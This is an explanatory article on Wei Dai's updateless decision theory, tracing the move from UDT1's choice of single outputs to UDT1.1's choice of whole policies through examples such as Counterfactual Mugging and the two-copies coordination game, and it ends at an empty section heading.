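# UDT 1.1: Wei Dai's change from choosing actions to choosing whole policies

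## How the first version of updateless decision theory chose an action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the standard account, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory (UDT) omits the revision step. Wei Dai published it on LessWrong on 13 August 2009 and amended it on 19 February 2010, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. An agent using the 2009 version, UDT1, looks for the best action in its actual situation. An agent using the amended version, UDT1.1, looks for the best complete rule covering every situation it could be in, then does what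 that rule prescribes for its actual one.

Dai recalled in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that the "original reason" for thinking in an updateless direction was anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one is an observer in a particular position. One such puzzle supposes that a machine duplicates a person and each duplicate wakes without knowing which one it is, then asks what probability each should assign to being the original. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) adds several other problems, including Newcomb's Problem, where a predictor has put a large sum in a box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a smaller sum behind.

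Dai (2001) described an early version of the idea eight years before UDT, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message to the everything-list mailing list. The message imagines a question-answering machine that locates every instance of itself, across all possible worlds, that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, the machine works out what would follow if all those instances gave it, and it returns the answer with the best result. Dai argued that a person betting on a coin toss can use the same procedure without asking how probable heads is. Much of UDT1 is this procedure specified in more detail.

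### The agent as a subroutine

In the 2009 post "Towards a New Decision Theory", Dai takes the point of view of a decision algorithm, a program S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai asks what difference it makes if S, on input X, returns Y rather than another string Z.

Dai first considers pure computation. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X gets Y back, and anyone who knows the rest of that program can work out what happens next. A program can also depend on S without calling it. Suppose it calls a different routine, S′, which always returns the same output as S for the same input. Fixing the output of S then fixes how that program runs, although no signal passes between them. The link can be partial. For example, S′ might return only the first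 bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. Such links, which hold by mathematics and need no causal contact, are called logical correlations. They let the theory deal with copies and predictors, since an accurate simulation of an agent is an example of S′.

Dai treats a physical universe as a "world program", a program that runs S as a subroutine. The agent does not know which program describes its universe, so it keeps a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3, ..., with preferences about how each one runs. If what it wants from one world does not depend on what happens in another, those preferences can be expressed as a weight for each program and a utility for each way the program might run. Dai suggested that the default list should cover every mathematical structure, arguing that nobody can rule out that all of them physically exist.

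Dai was partly trying to anticipate Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which has the same starting point. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized it as advice to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. The two theories differ in what the agent does with its observations.

### The UDT1 calculation

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out Dai's informal description as a formula. For an input X, the value of a possible output Y is

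EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and the agent returns whichever Y makes this largest.

E is a list ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of execution histories, one for each world program, so E1 is a complete record of how P1 might run. The sum goes over all such lists. U(E) is a number for how much the agent likes the whole list. Dai called M the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to one.

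M has to use probabilities because S cannot work out every mathematical consequence of its own output. Predicting what another program will do may be too hard, so the agent needs a way to assign probabilities to facts that are already logically determined. Dai assumed a subroutine that does this but did not specify how it works. McAllister notes that M does not need access to the world programs' source code and only has to assign probabilities to their histories.

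When the agent receives X, it considers each output it could return, estimates how all the world programs would probably go if it returned that output for X, scores the results with U, and picks the best output. X only identifies which entry in the agent's behaviour is being chosen. The agent never treats X as evidence against a world, so a history in which it never sees X keeps its full weight in the sum. An ordinary Bayesian would set the probability of such worlds to zero and scale up the rest. If a program neither calls S with input X nor depends in any other way on S's output for X, the agent can ignore it, but only because it adds the same amount to every option.

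### Counterfactual Mugging

The two ways of treating observations lead to different choices in a problem that Vladimir Nesov (2009) had posted to LessWrong earlier that year in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands on one side, Omega asks for $100. If it lands on the other, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 had the coin fallen the other way. Omega explains all this and reports that the coin has landed on the side where it asks for money.

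Dai turned the story into a short program (and swapped the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks on heads; Nesov has it ask on tails). The agent's balance starts at 100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S pays. On tails it never calls S at all. It calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on "heads", and it adds 10,000 if the predicted answer is to pay. With an accurate prediction the balances are:

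| Output for "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads ignores the tails column, compares 0 with 100, and refuses. UDT1 keeps both columns. In the notation above, the heads run and the tails run are two world programs, and U weights them equally, so M is needed only to assign probabilities to the prediction routine's output. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses, both according to M. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000p, and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so UDT1 pays whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. Omega can therefore be a rather poor predictor, as long as its prediction has some real link to the agent's output. If M's probabilities reflect no such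 link, p equals q and UDT1 refuses.

Nesov gives the expected gain from paying as $4,950, which is the same result with the agent's starting $100 subtracted from the $5,050. Nesov also points out that anyone told of the deal before the toss would want to bind themselves to it, for instance by a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to pay. But the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Several readers replied that the agent should therefore refuse, since the $10,000 is gone and paying cannot bring it back. They are right that the money is gone, and UDT1 does not deny it. UDT1 ranks outputs by how the whole set of worlds goes, including the ones the agent now knows it is not in, and a person who cares only about the world they are in has no reason to accept that ranking. Yudkowsky wanted an answer that an agent able to rewrite itself would not wish to change, and conceded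 that TDT did not supply one for this problem.

Another reply to Nesov introduces a rival being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × n, so paying is better only when n is below about a third. An updateless agent still uses that threshold after Omega has climbed out of the box and asked for the money. UDT1 therefore doesn't always pay, and its answer is only as good as the weights it had at the start.

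Dai's second example shows that an agent that never revises its probabilities can still behave as though it learns. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. For the first draw it should return 5/10. When its input is "one red ball so far", its output affects the score only in the orders of drawing that begin with red. The second ball is red in four ninths of those orders, so the agent gets the best average score by returning 4/9, which is also the probability that Bayesian updating gives.

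This kind of agreement can fail when copies are involved. Yudkowsky, responding to Dai's post, described a coin toss in which tails puts one person in a red room, while heads puts one copy in a red room and a googolplex of copies in green rooms. Someone who wakes in a red room and treats themselves as a random draw from the copies will be almost certain the coin landed tails. A UDT1 agent still bets as if the chances were even, because its output for "red room" takes effect once in each branch. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite" but thought there might be no way to avoid it.

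### Earlier searches over whole rules

UDT1 is therefore already fully updateless, because it weighs options by prior probabilities. But it does not choose a policy, a complete rule that gives an output for every possible input. Its formula varies the output for one input, X, and uses M to estimate what the algorithm returns for all the others. The two features are easy to confuse because the usual informal argument for paying Omega, that one should act as one would have committed to act in advance, sounds like an argument about policies. Nesov, whom Dai credited with solving Counterfactual Mugging without updating, did put it that way in reply to the 2009 post, as ordinary maximisation applied to "a choice of strategy as a whole".

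Dai had been comparing whole rules, on and off, since 2002. In *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai 2002), a person is about to be divided into four copies. Two will see the millionth binary digit of pi and two will see its opposite, and each copy earns a pleasant experience by guessing the true digit. Before the copying, the person compares two strategies, repeating the digit shown or guessing its opposite. Each strategy is a rule from inputs to outputs, and Dai judged it by the combined result for all four copies. One rule yields two identical very pleasant experiences, and the other yields one of those and one slightly less pleasant. A person who values variety could reasonably prefer the second outcome, even though a copy that reasons as a random member of the four would have to prefer the first.

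A month later, *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) reduced the number of copies to two. If both copies choose option 1, their original wins a good television and a stereo. If both choose option 2, the original wins two televisions, which is worse. Neither copy knows which one it is, so both have the same input, and a policy here is a single output. Dai also withdrew the earlier message's proposal that a copy should consider itself to be all the copies at once. Dai now argued that this rule fails when players have different interests, because two prisoners with amnesia about which of them they are would cooperate under it, although each could expect a shorter sentence by defecting. Dai proposed using game theory instead, with the copies as players who coordinate on the better equilibrium.

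The clearest forerunner of UDT1.1 is a comment that Dai wrote below the 2009 post. Dai imagined that the creator of S had unlimited time and computing power, and wrote a giant lookup table with the best output for every input S might meet. Given input X, S should work out what the table's entry for X would have been and return it. This is effectively policy selection, because the optimising is done over the whole table and the actual input is used only to find the right row. Unlike UDT1.1, the algorithm uses the creator's own decision theory to fill the table, and so inherits the creator's faults. For example, a creator who counts only what an act causes would enter "refuse" for Omega's request if Omega had made its prediction before the programming began. In the same comment, Dai asked how this algorithm was related to the updateless one, and did not yet have an answer.

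In the urn example, Dai suggested that S could approximate the right predictions by generating random functions from draw histories to predictions, computing each function's average score, and keeping the best one. This is a search over whole rules, whereas the algorithm specified a few paragraphs earlier in the post tries out outputs for a single history. The difference does not affect the best choice in either of Dai's examples. Counterfactual Mugging has only one input on which the agent's output matters, and in the urn example the best prediction after one history does not depend on the prediction after any other.

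## The two-copies problem and the step that solves it

In the post that introduced UDT1.1, Dai gave a counterexample to an assumption he had made about UDT1. UDT1 compares outputs for only one input, but Dai had often talked as if it found the best policy. He assumed that if each run of the algorithm picked its best output, taking into account its logical correlations with the other runs, the runs should together follow the best policy without searching for it.

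Omega has copied an agent and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. The copies run the same program and want the same thing.

One world program describes this game. The program calls S once with input 1 and once with input 2, so it has four possible histories. To evaluate returning A for input 1, UDT1 needs its mathematical intuition, M, to supply what S(2) would be if S(1) were A.

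Suppose S(1)=A implies S(2)=A. Nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B, so S(1)=B must also imply S(2)=B. Both outputs are then worth $0, and UDT1 is indifferent. Both copies make the same default choice, so each gets $0.

Now suppose that S(1)=A implies S(2)=B. By the same symmetry, S(1)=B implies S(2)=A, so both outputs are worth $10 and UDT1 is again indifferent. It could therefore return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so each gets $0, and this time the assumption about the other copy was false.

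Probabilities between these extremes don't help. Let r be the probability M assigns to the copies choosing differently. If M treats A and B alike, r is the same for both outputs, so each output is worth 10r dollars and UDT1 faces a tie whatever r is. The tie is a problem because the copies need to break it in opposite ways but share one tie-breaking rule. A rule that used the number, such as A for odd inputs and B for even ones, would win this game but lose if Omega numbered the copies 1 and 3.

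Two copies that each tossed a fair coin would differ half the time and average $5 each, which is better than UDT1 does. S, as Dai defined it, can't toss a coin because the same input always produces the same output. If tossing a coin were a third option, and M treated the copies' choices as identical, UDT1 would choose it and average half the available money. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault but did not know the theory well enough to be sure.

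### Choosing the policy before reading the input

UDT1.1 starts by setting its input aside. It lists every policy it could implement, works out what would follow in the world programs if it implemented each one, and picks the best. Only then does it return to the input and look up the output that the chosen policy gives for it. In the two-copies problem there are four policies:

| Policy | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
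|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 tie, and Dai has the agent take S3. The copy with the number 1 therefore returns A. The other copy does the same calculation, also chooses S3, and returns B, so each gets $10.

The copies still break a tie in the same way, but the tie is now between whole policies, and they need to choose the same one. The rule can be arbitrary, such as "take the first one on the list", as long as both copies use it and it ignores the copy's number. If one copy took the first of the best policies and the other took the last, copy 1 would follow S3, copy 2 would follow S4, and both would return A. Copies with the same code automatically share a rule, but agents with different code might not.

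McAllister wrote UDT1.1 as a formula too. The value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

and the algorithm finds the policy f* that makes this largest. On receiving input X, it returns f*(X). The candidates for f are all the mappings from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing.

The histories E and the utility function U are the same as in UDT1. M still takes a list of histories, but it now takes a policy instead of an input and an output. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The actual input does not appear in the sum, so the agent can do the whole calculation before it receives an input. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation.

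In UDT1.1, M no longer has to estimate how S(2) would respond to a change in S(1). UDT1 needed that estimate, and no estimate that treated the copies and the options alike was useful. A UDT1.1 policy specifies both outputs, so M(S3, E) is 1 for the history in which the runs return A and B, and 0 for the other three. UDT1.1 therefore doesn't rely on logical correlation to coordinate the agent's own outputs on different inputs, but logical correlation still matters elsewhere. In Counterfactual Mugging, for example, M has to estimate how closely Omega's prediction follows the agent's policy.

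Nesov objected that a mapping from inputs to outputs could not represent a strategy that unfolds over several exchanges, where each new input depends on the previous output. Dai replied that the input includes the agent's memories, so each later stage of an exchange has its own input. Nesov accepted that this works. In the same discussion, McAllister objected that an agent that cannot limit its future memory cannot limit the number of possible inputs, so there may be infinitely many policies and no best one. Nesov suggested reading the formula as a definition of the best decision, which a real program would approximate as well as its resources allowed.

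### Cases without a tie

UDT1 was indifferent in every calculation above, so its only flaw might be how it breaks ties. We can test this by making both copies prefer one of the two winning outcomes. Suppose each gets $12 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and $10 if they do the reverse. UDT1.1 now picks S3 outright.

Whether UDT1 succeeds here depends on how M works. Some people who discuss UDT prefer a version that uses proofs instead of probabilities, because it gives definite answers. On receiving input X, a proof-based UDT1 agent looks for theorems of the form "if every instance of me that receives X takes this action, the utility will be this much", and takes the action with the highest proved utility. On input 1, the agent fails because there is no obvious theorem to find, not because of a tie, since the payoff also depends on what happens on input 2.

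UDT1 can do better with probabilities. Suppose M again gives a single probability r that the copies differ, whichever output this copy returns. For copy 1, A is worth 12r and B is worth 10r, and for copy 2 these values are swapped. As long as r is above zero, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get $12 each. The unequal prizes give the copies opposite preferences, which they lacked in Dai's version.

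The probabilistic version also fails if the prize for choosing differently goes back to $10 and each copy gets $1 when both choose A. Now A is worth 10r + (1 − r) to either copy and B is worth 10r, so A is strictly better unless r is exactly 1. UDT1 therefore has no tie to break, and both copies choose A and get $1 each. UDT1.1 values the four policies at 1, 0, 10 and 10, and each copy gets $10. As long as M treats the copies alike, only a difference in their payoffs can make them choose differently.

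### The button game and the dispute over equilibria

In another test, the players don't have to act differently from each other. Alice and Bob, who follow the same decision theory, sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each. An experimenter tells each which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they win nothing.

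Obeying pays more whatever the other player does, either $500 instead of $100 or $100 instead of nothing. But a proof-based UDT1 player can't find that choice. Told to press button 1, the player tries to prove what the payoff would be if everyone told to press button 1 complied. The other player may have been told to press button 2, so the player can't prove any particular sum. The player could prove that obeying brings at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, but the procedure looks for exact values. A UDT1.1 player considers the policy of pressing whichever button the experimenter names, proves that it yields $500, and then looks up which button to press.

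The game is much less of a problem for UDT1 with probabilities. Let a be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and b the probability that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400a and disobeying is worth 100b. Disobeying is never worth more than obeying, and is worth the same only if the player is certain that the other will do the opposite. The button game is therefore good evidence against the proof-based UDT1 but weak evidence against the version that Dai specified.

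The game comes from a LessWrong exchange about what UDT1.1 adds. The participants discussed this in terms of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. The inventor of the button game argued that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable and has nothing to do with selecting among them. The button game has a single equilibrium, and the proof-based UDT1 misses it. Other games have several equilibria and don't require UDT1.1. Suppose the experimenter gives no instructions and pays both players $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. If nothing in the rooms tells the players apart, they have the same input. UDT1 can then prove that the payoff is $200 if every instance with that input presses button 2, so it presses button 2.

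The other participant thought of UDT1.1 as a way of selecting an equilibrium. When the players share the same goals and each has a different input, the best policy is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching alone, everyone would gain, so the original policy would not have been the best. Choosing the best policy therefore means choosing the best equilibrium. On this view, even UDT1's success in the $200 game is uncertain, because in the probabilistic version it depends on an assumption about how the players' choices are correlated, and UDT1 has no mechanism that would reliably produce that assumption.

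This argument drew on a result in Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Taylor defines a test that a policy passes if an agent following it would see no reason to depart from it. The agent uses causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by its effects, and takes its probabilities from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours worlds with more observers in the agent's position. Every policy that is best overall passes the test, but so do some worse policies.

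The absent-minded driver shows how a bad policy can pass. A driver will come to two identical exits and cannot remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first. In one variant, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best policy is plainly to keep driving. But a driver whose policy is to leave at every exit can be sure of being at the first one. Driving on just this once would lead to the second exit, where the policy is still to leave, for a payoff of 0. No single departure looks worthwhile, so the driver settles for 1. (UDT1 avoids this trap, because both exits present the same input and one choice of output covers them both.)

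The description in terms of reachable equilibria fits Dai's own problem better. When UDT1 makes both copies choose A, either could gain by switching, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The other description suits a game in which the numbered copies get $10 each if both choose A, $4 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If M assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing B, whatever this copy does, UDT1 returns B on both inputs and each copy gets $4. UDT1.1 returns A on both inputs, and each copy gets $10. The participants were therefore partly describing different examples, and policy selection helps in both.

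### Whether UDT1 could have managed without the change

Some readers of the 2010 post responded by solving the problem. Dai agreed that this was easy, and had included a solution in the post, but wanted to know whether an agent could find the answer by considering logical correlation alone, as UDT1 was supposed to. One reader did not see why that would be desirable, since "surely one just wants to make the right decisions". But Dai was looking for an algorithm that would solve this problem and any other it might be given, and an account of how a person would choose does not provide one. A person who reasons that number 1 should take A and number 2 should take B has already chosen a policy, which is the step missing from UDT1.

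McAllister made a more technical objection: some UDT1 agents do win the game. M is an unspecified part of the theory, so McAllister specified one:

| Input received | Expected result of returning A | Expected result of returning B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other copy returns B, $10 each | Other copy returns B, $0 |
| 2 | Other copy returns A, $0 | Other copy returns A, $10 each |

With this M, UDT1 returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. The expectations are also reasonable, because if someone interfered with the first run and made it return B, the second run would still return B, as in the table.

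Nesov called this cheating. A suitable M can make UDT1 take any available action in any problem, even the worst action, so the existence of an M that wins shows very little. McAllister then tried to derive M without assuming the answer, by imposing three conditions. M must give a single history, with certainty, for each output. The agent must get the utility it expects. And if the output of one run were changed and the other left alone, the result must be the history that M gives for the changed output. McAllister went through the possible cases and found that only two functions met all three conditions. One leads to A and B, the other to B and A, and both win.

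This happens because the third condition makes each run take the other's actual output as fixed, and the best response to a fixed output in this game is to return the opposite one. In effect, the conditions require an equilibrium. They are not enough in the game that pays $10 for two As and $4 for two Bs, because an M under which both copies return B satisfies all of them. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would work in general.

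Nesov also objected that M is supposed to be a general algorithm that computes its probabilities from the world program, so the agent's builder cannot pick M's values for a particular game. He added that nothing in the game favours either of the two surviving functions, so M would have no basis for being certain of one of them. McAllister suggested that the builder could choose between them with a tie-breaking rule such as alphabetical order. This would work, but the builder would then be choosing between complete plans for the two copies, which UDT1.1 does itself.

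Nesov thought UDT1 might be rescued in another way. The inputs 1 and 2 are different, and M's probabilities depend on what it can prove with limited resources, so M need not assign the same probabilities to both copies' outputs. Even a slight difference might be enough. Suppose M assigns copy 1 a slightly higher probability of returning A than B, and copy 2 the reverse, whatever the other copy does. Then copy 1's best output is A and copy 2's is B, so they win. But if M assigns A the higher probability for both, each copy returns B and they get nothing. Dai could find nothing in UDT1 that would make M favor opposite outputs for the two inputs, and asked Nesov how the symmetry might be broken.

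Nesov had no specific mechanism, and acknowledged that the agent before the copying clearly controls both copies, while it is far from clear how one copy could control the other afterwards. Nesov still expected a solution to exist at the level of single outputs. Two agents that had never been one agent could be in the same game, and they would have no shared starting point from which to choose a policy.

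## What policy selection needs and where it stops working

UDT1.1 solves the two-copies problem under easy conditions, any of which can fail. Only two inputs matter, so there are just four policies, and each one's payoff is easy to see. The copies share their code and preferences, and both have time to finish the calculation.

### What counts as input

A UDT1.1 agent puts its input aside before choosing a policy. On a literal reading of Dai's definition in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, that input includes Omega's explanation of the game, because the explanation is among the agent's memories. The agent then has to choose its policy without knowing that the game is happening, and its prior has to give the game some weight among everything else it might face. The table of four policies is shorthand that covers only two of the bit strings the agent could receive, those in which Omega has described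 the game.

In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant noted that Dai's agent hears its number before it hears the rules, and doubted that it should always act as if it didn't know the number, since learning it might change what the agent wants. Suppose Omega will destroy copy 1 if the choices match and copy 2 if they differ. A copy that knows its number and wants to survive might choose at random so that the other can't take advantage of it. A UDT1.1 agent that cares equally about both copies and hasn't looked at its number is indifferent among the four policies, because each destroys exactly one copy.

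Another participant replied that this is a reason to choose early. An agent that expects its preferences to change should settle important matters before they do. The two eventually agreed to define the input more narrowly, as whatever the agent has not yet received or processed, and to treat everything else it knows as part of its program. This definition makes Dai's solution more fragile, because copies that have already processed their numbers are running different programs and are not guaranteed to choose the same policy.

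### The number of policies

The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With two outputs, two inputs give 4 policies and thirty inputs give 1,073,741,824. McAllister requires the designer to specify the set of candidates but gives no method for searching it other than evaluating every candidate.

The number of policies grows even faster for an agent that remembers what it has seen. Suppose it makes one of two observations after each move, and its policy must specify a move for every possible history. Over five moves there are 31 histories and about 2 billion policies, and over ten there are 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10^307 policies. With no limit on memory, there are infinitely many policies.

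In *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts on the Alignment Forum, Diffractor tried to make policy selection manageable. No shortcut works in every environment, because for any given policy, an environment could reward the agent only for following that policy exactly in every conceivable situation, and the agent might have to try nearly every policy to find it. Diffractor excluded such environments by assuming that the probabilities of later observations change in proportion to small changes in the probabilities of the agent's actions. The agent then needs to know only how its behaviour in each situation affects every other situation.

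*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* reduces the burden again. The agent now estimates how its behaviour in each future situation affects its present expected utility, without working out where the benefit comes from. Someone might believe, for example, that refusing to reveal secrets generally pays, without knowing on which occasions. With a possible actions, o possible observations at each step, and n steps, the savings are roughly these:

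| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed | With a = 2, o = 2, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How the environment responds to every policy | o^(n+1) × a^(o^n) | 4 × 10^311 |
| How each situation affects every other | a × o^(2n) | 2 million |
| How each situation affects present utility | a × o^n | 2,000 |

The last figure still grows exponentially with n. Grouping similar situations together could slow the growth, but Diffractor had no principled way to group them.

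The method that makes these savings also gives up the coordination between situations that UDT1.1 was meant to provide. It improves a policy in small steps until no small step helps. For example, in the game that pays each copy $10 for two As, $4 for two Bs, and nothing for a mismatch, suppose both copies start out choosing A with a probability below 2/7. Any small increase in that probability by either copy lowers the expected payoff, so small steps lead to two Bs and $4 each. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the series has only five.

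In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also move away from choosing whole policies. They study when an agent has no incentive to modify itself. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, it is easy to prove that a UDT1.1 agent has no such incentive, but they find the proof unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision in one huge calculation. They argue that a powerful agent will realistically have to do new work when it meets a new situation, so they prefer UDT1. However, their simplest proof for UDT1 assumes that the coordination failures that led Dai to replace it don't occur.

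### Judging a policy the agent will not follow

An agent that compares four policies will follow only one of them. Its program is fixed, so if it follows S3, the statement "this program follows S4" is mathematically false, but M still has to estimate what would happen if the statement were true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named policy selection and "logical counterfactuals", or suppositions of this kind, as two promising research directions. UDT1.1 needs both, because Dai never specified how M should handle such suppositions.

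A commenter on Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) suggested a version of the proof-based UDT1 that proves only a minimum utility for each action and takes the action with the highest minimum. The same rule could apply to policies. If an agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action would bring it any utility at all, because a false statement implies everything. The action would then get the highest possible score. Unless another action had the same score, the agent would take it, making the original proof false. An agent whose proof system proves only truths will therefore never find such a proof, so its inability to predict itself protects it. It can still fail by not finding the proofs it needs.

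Dai preferred another approach, according to Nate Soares of MIRI. The agent has probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet settled, including statements about its own policy, and it conditions on those statements as it would on ordinary evidence. Demski and colleagues write UDT1.1 this way:

π* = argmax over π of E(u | π* = π)

Inside the expectation, π* is the agent's name for whatever policy it follows. The agent doesn't yet know which policy that is, so it can suppose each candidate in turn without contradicting itself. But it can't condition on a statement it gives probability zero, and with thirty inputs and two possible outputs for each, the average policy has a probability of less than one in a billion. Nothing obvious keeps the agent's estimates sensible when it conditions on something so unlikely. The problem is worse with infinitely many inputs, and Demski and colleagues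 prefer to condition on one output at a time, as UDT1 does.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to supposing mathematical falsehoods. He was criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), MIRI's later theory, which also asks what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return. Schwarz pointed out that mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, including contradictions. On that reading, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He added that an agent certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic can't coherently suppose something they rule out. He also asked what should stay fixed, for example whether we may assume that the outputs for other problems stay the same when we suppose a different output for one.

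In UDT1.1, a policy specifies the agent's output for every input, which answers the last question for the agent's own behaviour but not for other programs that resemble it. Schwarz's point about coherence is strongest against an agent that knows every consequence of its axioms. The agent Dai had in mind doesn't, but someone still has to explain how it should reason without that knowledge. Schwarz suggested supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. That would suit a person better than Dai's agent, which has access to its source code and for which the claim is again mathematical.

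### Agents with different code or preferences

Dai called the repair straightforward only where every agent already has the same source code and preferences. The repair can fail when two separate agents play the two-copies game with unequal prizes and each cares only about its own money. Under S3, agent 1 gets $12 and agent 2 gets $10, and under S4 these are swapped. Agent 1 therefore chooses S3 and returns A. Agent 2 chooses S4 and also returns A, so both get nothing. Each agent chose the best policy for itself, but a policy assigns outputs to both players and each agent controls only its own output.

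Dai had hoped that agents pursuing their own preferences would arrive at a "good and fair" outcome by considering their logical correlations. The two-copies problem made him doubt that any general method of this kind exists. If logical correlation can't always coordinate two copies that want the same thing, it is unlikely to settle a conflict between agents that want different things. He suggested working from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and finding a way to get them to join.

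In the example, the agents could agree to maximise their total winnings. S3 and S4 would then tie at $22, and a shared coin toss could decide between them. Dai mentions two problems but does not solve them. Most preferences, unlike dollars, have no common unit for adding them up, and an agent that expects to do better alone may refuse to join.

### Time to think

Even agents with the same decision theory can fail to cooperate if one has longer to think. Dai's example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Agent A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A through to A's decision. B then treats A's move as settled, and defecting earns B one point more than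 cooperating, whatever A does. If A can foresee this, it should defect too, and both get 1 instead of 2.

Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem. Policy selection doesn't prevent it, because B learns A's move by calculating rather than from the input it sets aside.

Two variants of Newcomb's Problem that Dai described in April 2010 cause the same problem for a single agent, because a table of inputs and outputs doesn't record how long a decision takes or how predictable it is. In one, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts that the agent will take one box only if the simulated agent chooses to within that time. The real agent has 10^200 steps available, and UDT1 seems to spend too long thinking. In the other, Omega puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it predicts the agent will choose, so the agent does best by being hard to predict.

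In January 2011 Dai proposed UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn into and when to do so. Its mathematical intuition runs continuously, with regular interruptions. At each interruption, the agent estimates, for every program T, what would follow if it became T at that moment. It then becomes the program with the best estimated outcome. One option is to keep thinking and reconsider later.

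In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could turn into a program K that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. B might still simulate A, but it would now discover that A has become K and will defect unless B becomes K too. B therefore gets 2 by becoming K in time and 1 by defecting. Dai thought it plausible that A would choose K, but didn't prove it.

UDT2 could also handle the two copies. Let T be the program "return A on input 1, otherwise return B". If, according to M, the other copy will probably become T when one does, then becoming T is worth nearly $10. The copies only have to choose the same program, so a positive correlation is enough. However, a program with A and B swapped does equally well, so the copies still need to break that tie in the same way, even though each can see its own number. UDT2 also has no built-in rule about ignoring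 the input, which Dai thought might make it a better starting point for bargaining problems.

Nesov immediately objected that UDT2 was just UDT1 with outputs of the form "turn into program T at time t". Dai never gave a precise formulation and, when reposting the idea years later, was "not very happy with it". A major difficulty is deciding when to stop thinking. If the agent commits too early, its beliefs may be so poor that it turns into a foolish program. If it waits, it may learn that another agent has already committed, and have to give way. Agents that understand this have a reason to commit before their rivals. Dai reported working on these "commitment races" on and off since 2009 without much progress.

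In a series on policy selection, Diffractor tried to let the agent keep thinking without abandoning its earlier plans. Diffractor distinguishes observations, which the agent can plan for, from the results of its own calculations, which are "unplanned". Adding these results to the policy's input doesn't help, because choosing a policy for the larger set of inputs takes further calculations, whose results are also unplanned. Instead, the agent uses its current beliefs to judge how a choice affects its future, and judges effects on other branches using the beliefs of its latest past self that did not know which branch it would be in. In Counterfactual Mugging, that self is the agent just before the coin toss. The agent can still abandon an earlier plan if it later finds that far more is at stake than it had expected.

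### Several updateless agents at once

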